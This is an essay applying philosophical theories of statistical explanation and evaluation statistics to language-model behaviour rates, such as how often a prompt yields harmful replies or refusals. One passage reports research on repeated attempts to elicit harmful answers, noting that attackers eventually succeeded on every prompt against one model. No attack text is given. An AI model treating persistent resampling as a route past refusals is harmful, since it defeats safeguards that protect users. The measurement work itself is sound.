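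Of the alpha particles from uranium-238, 23% have a slightly lower energy than the other 77%. Railton's derivation explains only the fact that a decay took place, whatever its energy, and the probability of that fact is the sum of the probabilities of the two kinds of decay. The probability of a class of outputs is likewise the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it. If someone could derive the 5%, they would have explained, in Railton's sense, the fact that the reply was harmful, but not its wording.

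He also replaces Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity with a simpler one, that the law be true. If uranium nuclei came in two undiscovered types with different decay rates, the law in step 1 would give the correct average, but it would be false because no nucleus would have the average probability. The same can easily happen with a measured rate. Suppose the 5% is an average over two versions of the operator's instructions, one with a rate of 9% and the other with 1%. Then no run had a 5% chance of harm, so there is no such chance to explain.

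For a language model, step 1 is the hard part. Running the prompt a thousand times would be enough to estimate the probability, but Railton would want it derived from the network and its settings. (A later section looks at how far researchers have got with this.) With such a derivation, one could tell the user that the reply had a 5% chance of being harmful, why it had that chance, and that it did turn out to be harmful.

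### Whether a seed rules this out

Railton's model seems to exclude language models altogether. He writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance", and he means physical chance, as in radioactive decay. But the reply was bound to be harmful with the seed and everything else held fixed. The runs also fail to meet Salmon's strict standard, because dividing them by seed gives some groups that are always harmful and others that never are.

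The same is true of coins and roulette wheels, and most philosophers have been less strict about them. Salmon calls a class practically homogeneous if we know which factors would divide it further but determining them in each case is too much trouble, and he gives coin tosses as an example. Cuffaro (2008), in *A Metaphysically Neutral Theory of Singular Scientific Explanation*, argues for keeping the essentials of Railton's model without its commitment to probabilities as physical tendencies.

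That seems right for language models, where the probability has a concrete meaning even without physical chance. A random number generator with 32-bit seeds has about 4.3 billion possible seeds. If the prompt leads to harm in 5% of runs, about 215 million of those seeds produce a harmful reply. The network, the prompt and the settings determine this number, so it changes if someone edits the prompt. One can ask why it is so large even if nothing in the computer happens by chance. The 5% is also a user's chance of getting a harmful reply, as long as the method of picking seeds doesn't favour the harmful ones.

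### Explaining only the probability

Woodward rejects the assumption that these models explain single outcomes, and acknowledges that few philosophers have agreed with him. In his view, explaining something means showing what it depends on, so that we can tell how it would have differed under other conditions. Quantum theory shows how the probability that a particle crosses a barrier depends on the barrier's height and the particle's energy. It doesn't explain the crossing itself in this way, because the particle might still have crossed or not crossed if the probability had been higher or lower. Woodward concludes that the theory explains the probability but not the single event, however likely that event was.

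Woodward says the same about frequencies. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of being harmful, and exactly 50 of 1,000 runs turn out harmful. The probability of exactly 50 is only about 6%, so Hempel would have to explain a range instead, such as 36 to 64. But every probability distribution makes some range highly probable, and the theory of explanation gives no basis for choosing one. The count is still good evidence that the probability of harm is near 5%. Woodward insists on distinguishing evidence from explanation because other philosophers have tried to settle what counts as an explanation by looking at what scientists accept as evidence. Strevens, for instance, defended high probabilities by pointing out that physicists accepted statistical mechanics because it made the observed spreading of gases nearly certain. Clatterbuck replied with an example from genetics. Two brown-eyed parents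 who both carry the gene for blue eyes have a one-in-four chance of having a blue-eyed child, and that low probability doesn't count against the theory. Woodward thinks both examples show only that a good theory gets the probabilities right.

Woodward accepts that syphilis explains Jones's paresis because Jones would not have had paresis without syphilis. This holds regardless of the 25%, since nothing else causes paresis. If something else could have caused it in Jones's case, we could not be sure that syphilis was responsible.

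This gives a test for the harmful reply. If the model never gives a harmful reply without the sentence "I'm a nurse", the sentence explains why this reply was harmful. If the rate without the sentence is 1%, the reply might have been harmful anyway, and a later section describes how to quantify that possibility. In both cases, the sentence helps to explain why the rate with it is 5%.

For a single harmful reply, Railton and Woodward would cite almost the same facts: its probability, what that probability depended on, and that the reply occurred. They disagree about whether these facts explain the outcome. Woodward argues that claiming they do makes no difference to how we judge a theory, and it seems to make no difference here either. Both accept that one can explain why the probability is 5%, which is all that a class-level explanation requires.

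### Why this rather than that

People often ask why a reply was harmful *rather than* harmless. David Lewis argued in "Causal Explanation" (1986) that chance events don't allow this kind of explanation. One can explain a chance event by describing what led up to it. But the same things would have led up to the other outcome if it had occurred, so they can't explain why one occurred rather than the other.

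Christopher Hitchcock took the opposite side in "Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism" (1999). He proposed setting aside every outcome except the two in the question, and then asking whether a factor changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the nurse sentence has these effects:

| Reply | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5% | 1% |
| Harmless help | 50% | 90% |
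| Refusal | 45% | 9% |

If we count only harmful replies and harmless help, the harmful share is 5/55, or 9%, with the sentence and 1/91, or 1%, without it. The sentence therefore helps explain why the model gave a harmful reply rather than harmless help. If we count only harmful replies and refusals, the harmful share is 10% with or without the sentence. So the sentence doesn't help explain why the model gave a harmful reply rather than refusing, even though it made harmful replies five times as common.

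Hitchcock and Lewis both have a point, because they compare different things. Hitchcock's test compares runs with the sentence in the prompt to runs without it. Lewis's argument applies to two runs of the same prompt, one harmful and one harmless. The sentence was there both times, so it can't explain why the outcomes differed.

With a seeded model, the different seeds account for the difference between the two runs' outputs. The runs therefore did not have exactly the same history, and Lewis's argument no longer applies. Someone who replayed them could report that the first random number picked "Sure" in one run and "I" in the other, and that later draws picked the rest of each response. This would correctly answer the user's question, but the numbers came from a generator that had no access to the request.

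## Explaining a pattern while leaving its details open

An explanation of why 5% of the replies to a prompt are harmful leaves out the wording of every reply. Several philosophers and at least one economist have argued that an explanation can leave out detail on purpose and still be good.

### Hayek's pattern predictions

The economist Friedrich Hayek made an early case for explaining patterns without predicting their details in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955). He thought discussions of scientific method relied too much on classical physics, whose procedures might not suit every other science. In economics or biology, too many things interact for anyone to measure them all. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) illustrates his view with the example of a footpath. One can explain how a footpath forms but usually can't predict exactly where it will run. Hayek called such an account an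 "explanation of the principle" and the forecast that comes with it a "pattern prediction".

Hayek argued that even vague pattern predictions count as predictions, because every prediction works by ruling things out and predictions differ only in how much they rule out. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reprints, he compares a forecast of the second at which the moon will be full tomorrow with a forecast that it will not be full tomorrow. The vaguer forecast can still be very useful. For example, a traveller may care more that there is no water along the route than about most precise facts.

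In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), Hayek compared such theories to algebraic equations whose values nobody can fill in. The invented example of a model whose answers begin with "Sure" or "No" can be put this way too. Let n be the probability of "No", s the refusal rate after "Sure", and r the refusal rate after "No". Then

P(refusal) = (1 − n) × s + n × r

Even without numbers, this means that the overall refusal rate must lie between s and r. If r is larger than s, any prompt change that raises n without changing s or r must make refusals more common.

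Hayek also warned against reducing such a system to simple laws of cause and effect. In the original example, where s was 0.1 and r was 0.9, raising n by 0.2 added 16 percentage points to the refusal rate. For a second prompt with the same s but an r of only 0.3, the same change adds 4 points. A tester who measured only the first prompt and concluded that 20 more answers in a hundred starting with "No" means 16 more refusals would be wrong about the second, although the same formula holds for both.

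### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek mostly wrote about missing data. Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, points out that the theory may be incomplete as well. He calls these the data problem and the theory problem. Measuring more carefully solves only the data problem.

Suppose the model has a third opening that the formula leaves out:

| Opening | Probability | Refusal rate after it | Contribution |
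|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| "Well" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The true refusal rate is 0.34. A theory that covers only "Sure" and "No" gives a rate of 0.24, even with perfect measurements. This incomplete theory is still useful because it implies that the rate is at least 0.24. Scheall calls this kind of forecast a partial pattern prediction.

He places predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement that rules out nothing, to 1, for one that rules out all but one possible event. Other things being equal, more data or a more complete theory moves a prediction up the scale. But he finds no general way to rank a complete theory with few measurements against an incomplete one with many, partly because some missing pieces matter more than others. Leaving out "Well" loses ten percentage points here, whereas leaving out an opening that occurs once in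 a thousand runs would lose at most a tenth of a point.

Developers can record every weight, prompt and seed of a language model, so the data problem is often small, unlike in economics. The theory problem is large, because nobody can tell from billions of weights which ones affect refusals and how they combine. A developer who replays a run can predict every word of it without understanding why refusals are common, so Hayek's view that explanation and prediction are two aspects of the same thing seems wrong for these systems.

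### Many routes to one result

Some patterns hold because many different histories lead to the same outcome. The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed such cases in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). His main example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females.

*Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* sets out the argument. If females are rarer than males, the average female has more children than the average male, because every child has one mother and one father. For example, if 20 females and 80 males have 160 children, the average is 8 per female and 2 per male. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce daughters will therefore have more grandchildren than other parents, and the tendency will spread. As the numbers even out, the advantage disappears. The same reasoning applies when males are rarer, so the population moves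 towards equal numbers in either case.

Fisher's argument explains the sex ratio without mentioning what it was a thousand generations ago or which animals mated. Sober argues that an ordinary causal explanation shows how the result actually came about, while an equilibrium explanation shows that it would also have come about from many other starting points. A biologist who knew the whole history but not Fisher's argument would miss that the other starting points lead to the same ratio.

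A single text from a language model usually has no such equilibrium. In the "Sure" or "No" example, a run that opens with "Sure" seldom ends in a refusal, so its ending depends heavily on its beginning. An agent that edits a program and reruns the tests until they pass can come closer to an equilibrium, because many different first edits may lead to passing tests.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related case in his essay "Belief in Intelligence". He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. If Kasparov played a weaker grandmaster, Yudkowsky would make the same guess about the next move whichever player's turn it was. He still expects Kasparov to win. That belief rules out the enormous number of final positions that are draws or losses, and its strength depends on how much probability he gives to the rest. He can hold it without foreseeing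 a single move because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and how well he plays.

A process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable result without having a goal. In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, a commenter notes that nobody can predict single coin tosses, yet about half of a large number will be heads. A process with a goal differs in what happens after a disturbance. Kasparov looks for another plan if an opponent blocks his, whereas ten heads in a row don't make tails more likely on the next toss.

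The 34% refusal rate is like the coin's odds, in that ten refusals in a row don't make the next run more likely to comply. To show that an agent's result is more like Kasparov's, a tester would have to block the agent's usual route and see whether it still reaches the same result.

### Causes that work whatever their details

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a more general account, which they called program explanation. In their best-known example, water boils in a closed glass flask and cracks it. A particular molecule struck the glass where it first gave way. But if that molecule had been elsewhere, another would have done the same, so the water's temperature explains the crack better than the molecule's path does.

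A higher-level property, such as temperature, can take many lower-level forms, such as different arrangements of molecules. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that such a property "programs for" an effect if the actual arrangement produces the effect and any other possible arrangement with that property would have done so too. The property also *makes a difference* to the effect if its absence programs for the absence of the effect.

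The definition has to be looser for language models, because hardly any property of a prompt guarantees a refusal. A looser version requires only that the refusal rate stay roughly the same across all prompts with the property. Suppose a tester words a request for help with picking a lock in forty ways, and the model refuses each version between 31% and 37% of the time. The content of the request then explains the rate, and the explanation can leave out the wording. If the rates range from 5% to 80%, the explanation has to include the wording. The tester should also use the same forty wordings for a harmless request, to check that the model refuses less often.

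The definition admits some properties that explain nothing. For example, "being in a state that leads to refusal" programs perfectly for refusal, since every form of that state leads to one. Scientific explanations can fail in the same way. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, gives the example of saying that a die came up 6 because its initial conditions were ones that lead to a 6. Salmon's ban on factors that rely on the outcome would exclude such properties. Bliss and Fernandez, in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, separately object that the framework covers only a limited range of explanations in sciences such as biology and economics.

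### The wheel of fortune

The account so far assumes the frequencies without explaining them. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Michael Strevens explains how a deterministic machine can produce steady frequencies.

Strevens's example is a wheel with equal numbers of equal-sized red and black sections. He assumes, for simplicity, that the speed of the spin alone determines where it stops. As the speed increases, the result switches between red and black. If we mark all the speeds on a line and colour each one by its result, we get narrow bands of red and black. Any short stretch that includes a few bands is about half red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy, and he calls the share of red the strike ratio. On a wheel with one-third of its sections red, the strike ratio would be one-third. A wheel that wobbled might not have a constant ratio.

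Suppose a croupier spins the wheel many times. Some speeds will be more common than others, but neighbouring speeds will be almost equally common. If 21 spins fall in one red band, perhaps 20 fall in the black band next to it. Red and black are therefore nearly equal within each pair of bands, and so nearly equal overall. A stronger croupier's spins would fall in different bands, but the result would be the same. According to Schwarz's *Microequiprobability*, any reasonably smooth distribution of speeds gives red and black about equal probability.

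The condition would fail if a croupier with superhuman control made every speed fall in a red band, because the wheel would then always stop on red. So the wheel's physics alone doesn't determine how often it stops on red, and philosophers disagree about what to add. Strevens adds facts about the human body and the speeds people actually produce, which make smooth spreads of speeds the normal case. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, adds the degrees of belief that a reasonable person could start with.

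Strevens also wants to separate frequencies that reflect how a process works from those that are accidents. He imagines people drawing 10,000 times from an urn in which half the balls are red and, by a fluke, getting red 90% of the time. He also imagines a country where 20 of 200 presidents have the first name James. No one should expect either frequency to continue. If people drew from the urn another 500 times, they would probably get red about half the time.

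The same test is useful for language models. If a prompt produces harmful replies in 5% of runs, about 6% of batches of 100 runs will contain nine or more of them. A tester who gets such a batch may look for something in the prompt that causes a 9% rate, although the true rate is 5%. Running the prompt again with new seeds would probably show this.

### Probability in a deterministic machine

For a language model with a pseudo-random generator, the seed is like the speed of the spin. A good generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated draws, so the seeds that lead to a harmful reply are scattered across the whole range. If they make up 5% of all seeds, a stretch of 10,000 consecutive seeds will usually contain between about 456 and 544 of them. About 5% of replies should therefore be harmful whether someone uses seeds 1 to 10,000, only even seeds, or seeds taken from a clock.

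The explanation of the 5% doesn't need to mention the seeds, because at each step the network, the prompt and the settings determine what share of the random number generator's range each token covers, and the generator's numbers are spread evenly across that range whichever seed it starts from.

Railton would object that these probabilities aren't physical chances. Strevens sets aside whether they are "real" and explains what would make statements about them true, using only how the machine works and facts about its starting conditions. On that view, "this prompt leads to harm 5% of the time" can be true of a deterministic program and can explain why batch after batch contains about 5% harmful replies.

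It isn't quite enough to say that the seeds are well spread, though. If we divide the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds into 1,000 equal stretches, each contains about 215,000 seeds that lead to harm. Picking one of these from each stretch gives 1,000 well-spread seeds that all produce harmful replies. Gijsbers raises this problem for the wheel, where a finite set of speeds could all fall in red bands however evenly they are spread.

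The claim therefore has to be about *nearly* all sets of seeds. Counting the possible sets of 1,000 seeds shows that fewer than one in a billion give 100 or more harmful replies. A tester would get one of these exceptions only by being extraordinarily unlucky or by choosing seeds in a way that favours certain outcomes. The second does happen, for example when a program resets the generator to the same seed before every request. Apart from numerical noise, the harm rate for that prompt will then be 0% or 100%.

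### Patterns loose enough to fit anything

Pattern explanations can be so vague that they fit whatever happens. "The model sometimes refuses because its training made it cautious" is compatible with a refusal rate of 1% or 90%. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1964 paper, describes a real conflict here between gaining insight into complex systems and a narrow reading of Karl Popper's rule that scientific theories must be open to refutation.

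The remedy is to say in advance what the explanation rules out. The algebraic formula does this, because a refusal rate outside the range between s and r would show that something in the formula is wrong. Similarly, a claim that some prompt leads to harm in 5% of runs would be wrong if a tester found 150 harmful replies in 1,000. No single reply could refute that claim, because it allows for both harmful and harmless ones.

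People can rescue any theory from contrary evidence with an excuse. Scheall jokes that someone who believes all swans are white could explain away black swans in Australia by claiming that the climate there affects birdwatchers' eyesight. Similarly, someone whose forecast about a model fails can blame the judge or an update to the model. Fixing the judge, the settings, the model version and the number of runs before starting helps prevent such excuses.

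### Details that turn out to matter

An explanation that omits details may also omit something important. Gijsbers raises this objection to Strevens, who thinks the best explanation of a pattern often leaves out individual events even when they are known. After a drought in 1976 on Daphne Major, one of the Galápagos islands, the finches' average beak size increased. The usual explanation is that only large, tough nuts were left to eat, and birds with large beaks could crack them more easily. Gijsbers asks us to suppose that four large-beaked finches narrowly escaped predators, and that the average would have fallen if they hadn't. He thinks an account that includes those escapes explains the increase better, because they made a difference to it. In his view, biologists leave such events out because they want to understand natural selection in general, not just what happened on one island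 in one year.

His argument is convincing for particular events, but it doesn't undermine class-level explanations. If a batch of 100 runs contains nine harmful replies instead of the expected five, the seeds partly explain the extra four. They don't explain why the probability of a harmful reply is 5%, because other seeds would have left it unchanged.

A tester can check whether an explanation can leave out a detail by changing that detail and seeing whether the pattern holds. Suppose again that a harm rate of 5% is an average over two versions of the operator's instructions, with rates of 9% and 1%. The rate will stay at 5% with new seeds as long as the two versions stay equally common, so the explanation can leave out the seeds. It has to include the instructions, because the rate changes when each version is run separately.

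The check covers only the changes that someone thought to make, and changing one detail at a time can miss details that matter in combination. For example, a model might refuse a request equally often in English and in French, and adding a polite opening to the English version might not change the refusal rate. If the model refuses the polite French version far less often, the explanation should include both the language and the opening, even though changing either one alone made no difference.

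## Measuring how often a behaviour occurs and what in the prompt changes it

When a tester compares how often a behaviour occurs with and without some detail of the prompt, both frequencies contain errors. The tester therefore needs to know how big a difference could arise even if that detail had no effect.

### Too few runs

If a class has probability p and a tester runs the prompt n times, the measured frequency typically misses p by about one standard error:

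√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a harm rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 100 runs, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many runs. Ten runs give only a rough idea. A tester who counts 8 refusals in 10 can conclude that the refusal rate is probably between about 49% and 94%. (Some behaviours are too rare to find by sampling at all, and a later section deals with those.)

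Comparing two versions of a prompt takes more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose again that the sentence "I'm a nurse" raises the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 5%. A tester needs about 280 runs with the sentence and 280 without it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The usual convention is to call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two rates were really equal, is below 5%.

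### Mistakes by the judge

More runs don't correct the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge's accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of outputs in the class that the judge recognises. Specificity is the share of all other outputs that it correctly leaves out. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate will on average be

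θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 5% of replies are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In every hundred replies, it flags on average 4.5 of the 5 harmful ones and 4.75 of the 95 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged replies are harmless.

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

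θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.05, as it should. But the tester has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its labels with human ones, and those estimates contain errors too. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, and the tester runs the prompt 1,000 times. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected rate a standard error of 2.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 10%. If the tester knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from having only 100 labelled harmless replies, because most of the 1,000 replies are harmless and an error in the specificity affects all of those. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a few outputs of each kind first, then labelling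 more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

The correction can also mislead when the judge recognises a behaviour better in one set of outputs than in another. Suppose an edit to the prompt leaves the refusal rate at 30% but makes the refusals less direct, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 95% to 75%. With a specificity of 95%, the measured rate falls from 32% to 26%. If the tester corrects both figures using the original sensitivity, they become 30% and 23%, and the false difference grows from 6 to 7 percentage points.

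Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which an LLM judge graded biology answers from one model much more reliably than answers from another. Applying the same correction to both models put the wrong one ahead, with high apparent confidence. To avoid this, people have to label some outputs from each version or model being compared.

### What an average hides

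Testers often report one average over many prompts. An average of 10% may mean that every prompt leads to the behaviour in 10% of runs, or that a tenth of the prompts always lead to it and the others never do.

Let pᵢ be the rate for prompt i, and p the average of these rates. Suppose someone picks a prompt at random, runs it once, and records 1 if the output belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of that record is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

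p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first part is the variation between runs of the same prompt, which is due to chance. The second is the variation between prompts. (The first part equals p minus the average of pᵢ², and the second equals the average of pᵢ² minus p², so they add up to p − p².)

| Prompts | Average rate | Within prompts | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
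| Half at 20%, the others at 0% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| A fifth at 50%, the others at 0% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| A tenth at 100%, the others at 0% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |

The prompts in the first row all have the same rate, so comparing them explains nothing. The explanation must be something they share, such as the model, its settings or the operator's instructions. In the last row, the explanation has to identify what sets a tenth of the prompts apart. The prompts in that row don't form a homogeneous class in Salmon's sense.

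Running each prompt once can't distinguish these cases, because a tenth of the outputs show the behaviour in every case. If each prompt is run twice, both outputs show the behaviour for 1% of prompts in the first row and 10% in the last.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this split, which an earlier paper, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), had applied to language models. It also shows where to spend the runs. If a tester draws N prompts from a larger pool and runs each K times, the variance of the measured average is

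between-prompt variance / N + within-prompt variance / (N × K)

With 100 prompts and 10 runs each, the standard error is 0.9 points in the first row and 3 points in the last. Treating the 1,000 outputs in the last row as independent would give a standard error less than a third of the true one. Adding prompts would reduce the true error in that row, but adding runs per prompt wouldn't.

The split between within-question and between-question variance depends on the temperature as well as on the prompts. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the variance was within questions at temperature 0.8 but between questions at 0.2, although the total hardly changed. This makes sense because a low temperature tends to push each question's success rate towards 0% or 100%.

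In Larsen's data on refusals, Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83% of all runs. All 20 of its answers got the same label on 68% of the 876 harmful prompts, and fewer than 16 did on 14% of them. Fewer than 16 answers shared a label on 89% of the copyright requests but on none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so these groups are rough. An explanation of the overall refusal rate would not account for this difference between topics. Larsen suggests that answers vary most where it is unclear what counts as harm.

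Judge errors can inflate the count of prompts whose label ever changes, though. If a judge mislabels 1% of answers at random, about 18% of stable prompts will appear to change at least once in 20 runs. Larsen's share of changing prompts for the same model fell from 32% to 27% with a different judge.

How much the prompt matters can depend on which property of the outputs is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured the originality and number of ideas that models produced. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in quantity. Variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively. A tester who studied only the number of ideas could wrongly conclude that prompts have little effect on the outputs.

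### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Differences in rates between prompts can also produce a pattern that doesn't appear for any single prompt. If a model makes k attempts at problem i and each succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. At a success rate of 50%, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.1%.

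Two earlier teams had found something different when they averaged over many problems. One gave models repeated attempts at mathematics, and the other made repeated attempts to get harmful answers out of them. In both cases the average failure rate shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power law, a × k⁻ᵇ. If b is 1, doubling the number of attempts only halves the failures. (Strictly, the teams measured the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.)

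Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to variation in success rates across problems. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the remaining failures come from problems with very low success rates.

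Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near p = 0. An even spread of success rates gives b = 1. They then checked the earlier teams' data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts, and the spread of success rates generally had the shape a power law requires.

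Llama 3 8B is the exception, and it supports this account. The attackers eventually succeeded on every harmful prompt, so no group of prompts had extremely low success rates, and the attackers' average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

The exponent therefore depends on the collection of prompts as well as the model. Adding many very hard prompts could change it without changing the model's success rate on the others. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because test designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern.

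### Finding the words that matter

Once a tester knows that a prompt often leads to a behaviour, the next step is to find out which parts of the prompt are responsible. Goethals and colleagues propose a search for what they call prompt-counterfactual explanations. It works like this:

1. Run the prompt several times, have the judge score every output, and combine the scores into one number, such as their average or the share of outputs in the class. If the number doesn't exceed a chosen threshold, there is nothing to explain.
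2. Replace one word with underscores, run the altered prompt as many times as the original, and calculate the number again. Do this for each word in turn.
3. If masking a word brings the number down to the threshold, keep that word as an explanation.
4. Try masking the remaining words in pairs and then in larger groups, starting with the words that lowered the number most. Skip any group that contains a smaller one that already works.

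The last rule keeps every explanation minimal, so that no part of it would be enough alone. The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. It needs many runs. With ten runs per version, a twelve-word prompt takes 130 runs before the search reaches any pairs.

In the earlier example of GPT-2's "horrible short story about a dog", the number was the average sentiment and the threshold was zero. Removing "horrible" moved the average across zero, so that word is an explanation. The explanation depends on the choice of threshold. If Goethals and colleagues had instead asked which words to remove so that very gloomy stories almost never occur, the search might have found a different explanation or none.

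They then ran three case studies with two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B:

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A news headline | The start of a sentence | A long story prompt |
| Masked units | Words | Words | Sentences |
| Runs per version | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Threshold | 5 right-leaning articles in 10 | 5 toxic outputs in 100 | Average negative score of 0 |

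Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to 3. Masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced OLMo's count to 0, and masking "to" reduced it to 1, even though that word has no political meaning.

Toxic outputs were much rarer, at 0.6% for OLMo, so Goethals and colleagues searched only the prompts that led to them most often. For a prompt about the website Breitbart and the Confederate flag, Llama's outputs were toxic in 9 of 100 runs. Masking either "Bannon" or "Under" reduced this to 0. In the third study, one prompt contained a mock argument about the right to own dogs. Masking two of its sentences lowered the negative score of Llama's stories from 0.96 to 0.

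Goethals and colleagues also tested whether the words they had found mattered in new prompts. They took the 20 words that most consistently explained right-leaning articles and picked 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's articles for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the figure fell to 31.4%. This is the best evidence for the method because the headlines were not used in the search.

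The other two follow-ups are weaker. New prompts made from words in the toxicity explanations led to toxic outputs 3.0% of the time, against 2.3% for words taken from the same toxic prompts at random, which is a small difference. In the sentiment study, paraphrasing the sentences that the search had picked lowered the average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the drop didn't depend on choosing the right sentences. (The random choice did hit a sentence from the explanation in about a third of cases.)

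### Ten runs and a dozen words

Many of the individual explanations could be due to chance. Suppose masking a word reduces the count of right-leaning articles from 8 in 10 to 4 in 10. If the word made no difference, the 12 right-leaning articles would be spread at random over the 20 runs. Under Fisher's exact test, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4, in either direction, would then occur about 17% of the time, so the fall isn't statistically significant.

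Each word the search tries also adds another chance of a false explanation. If a twelve-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 80% of the time whichever word is masked, each masked version still has a 3.3% chance of producing five or fewer right-leaning articles in ten runs, which counts as reaching the threshold in the published results. The chance that at least one of the twelve versions does so is 33%, or 86% if the true rate is 70%. Goethals and colleagues chose headlines that had scored high, and some of those probably did so by chance, so their true rates were lower than their scores suggest.

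A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. For twelve words the limit becomes 0.4%. With ten runs per version, a fall from 8 to 0 would pass, but one from 8 to 1 would not. To save runs, one can instead use ten runs only to pick out promising words, then test those words again with several hundred new runs.

Chance doesn't account for every result, however. For the headline "Boeing whistleblower from Kansas is 2nd to die in past 2 months", OLMo wrote right-leaning articles in 7 runs of 10. Masking any one of "from", "is", "2nd", "to" or "die" reduced the count to 0. This fall has a p-value of 0.3%, so it passes even the stricter limit. But it seems unlikely that "from" and "is" each make an article lean right. A row of underscores may make OLMo less likely to write an ordinary news article, whichever word it replaces. This would fit the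 fact that OLMo's headlines had 4.8 explanations on average, close to the maximum of five, and that nearly all were single words. Inserting underscores without removing any word would test this possibility.

### Testing whole output distributions

Another approach treats the effect of a prompt edit as a hypothesis to test statistically. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar proposed it in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and set out the full procedure in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). The procedure needs no judge; the tester samples the same number of outputs from the original and edited prompts and uses a separate model to measure how similar any two outputs are in meaning. If the edit has an effect, the similarities between the two groups should differ from those within the original group.

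To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester pools all the outputs, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the difference again. After many repeats, the p-value is roughly the share of splits that produced a difference at least as large as the original one. The test requires no further runs of the model.

Rauba and colleagues tried this on a medical question by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers much the same and four other roles to change them. For GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, and two of the other roles did. Several small models did not show this pattern. For Gemma 2 9B, for example, three medical roles had an effect and none of the others did.

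Rauba and colleagues tested nine models with eight roles each, and 18 of the 72 results were significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about four, so some of the effects must be real. But they recommend the Bonferroni correction for families of tests, and at most two of the 72 results could pass it. The method therefore gives stronger evidence that roles matter than that a particular role matters for a particular model.

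*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), a successor, applies a similar test to every token in a prompt. It swaps each token for others with similar meanings, which avoids the gap that masking leaves in the sentence. That gap may have distorted the results for the Boeing headline. In one of the paper's examples, the answer to a legal question depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

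These tests respond to any kind of shift in meaning, so explaining the probability of a class of behaviour still requires counting how often that class occurs. An edit that makes refusals friendlier changes the output distribution but may not change the refusal rate. An edit that lowers the refusal rate from 34% to 30% may change the overall similarities too little for these tests to detect.

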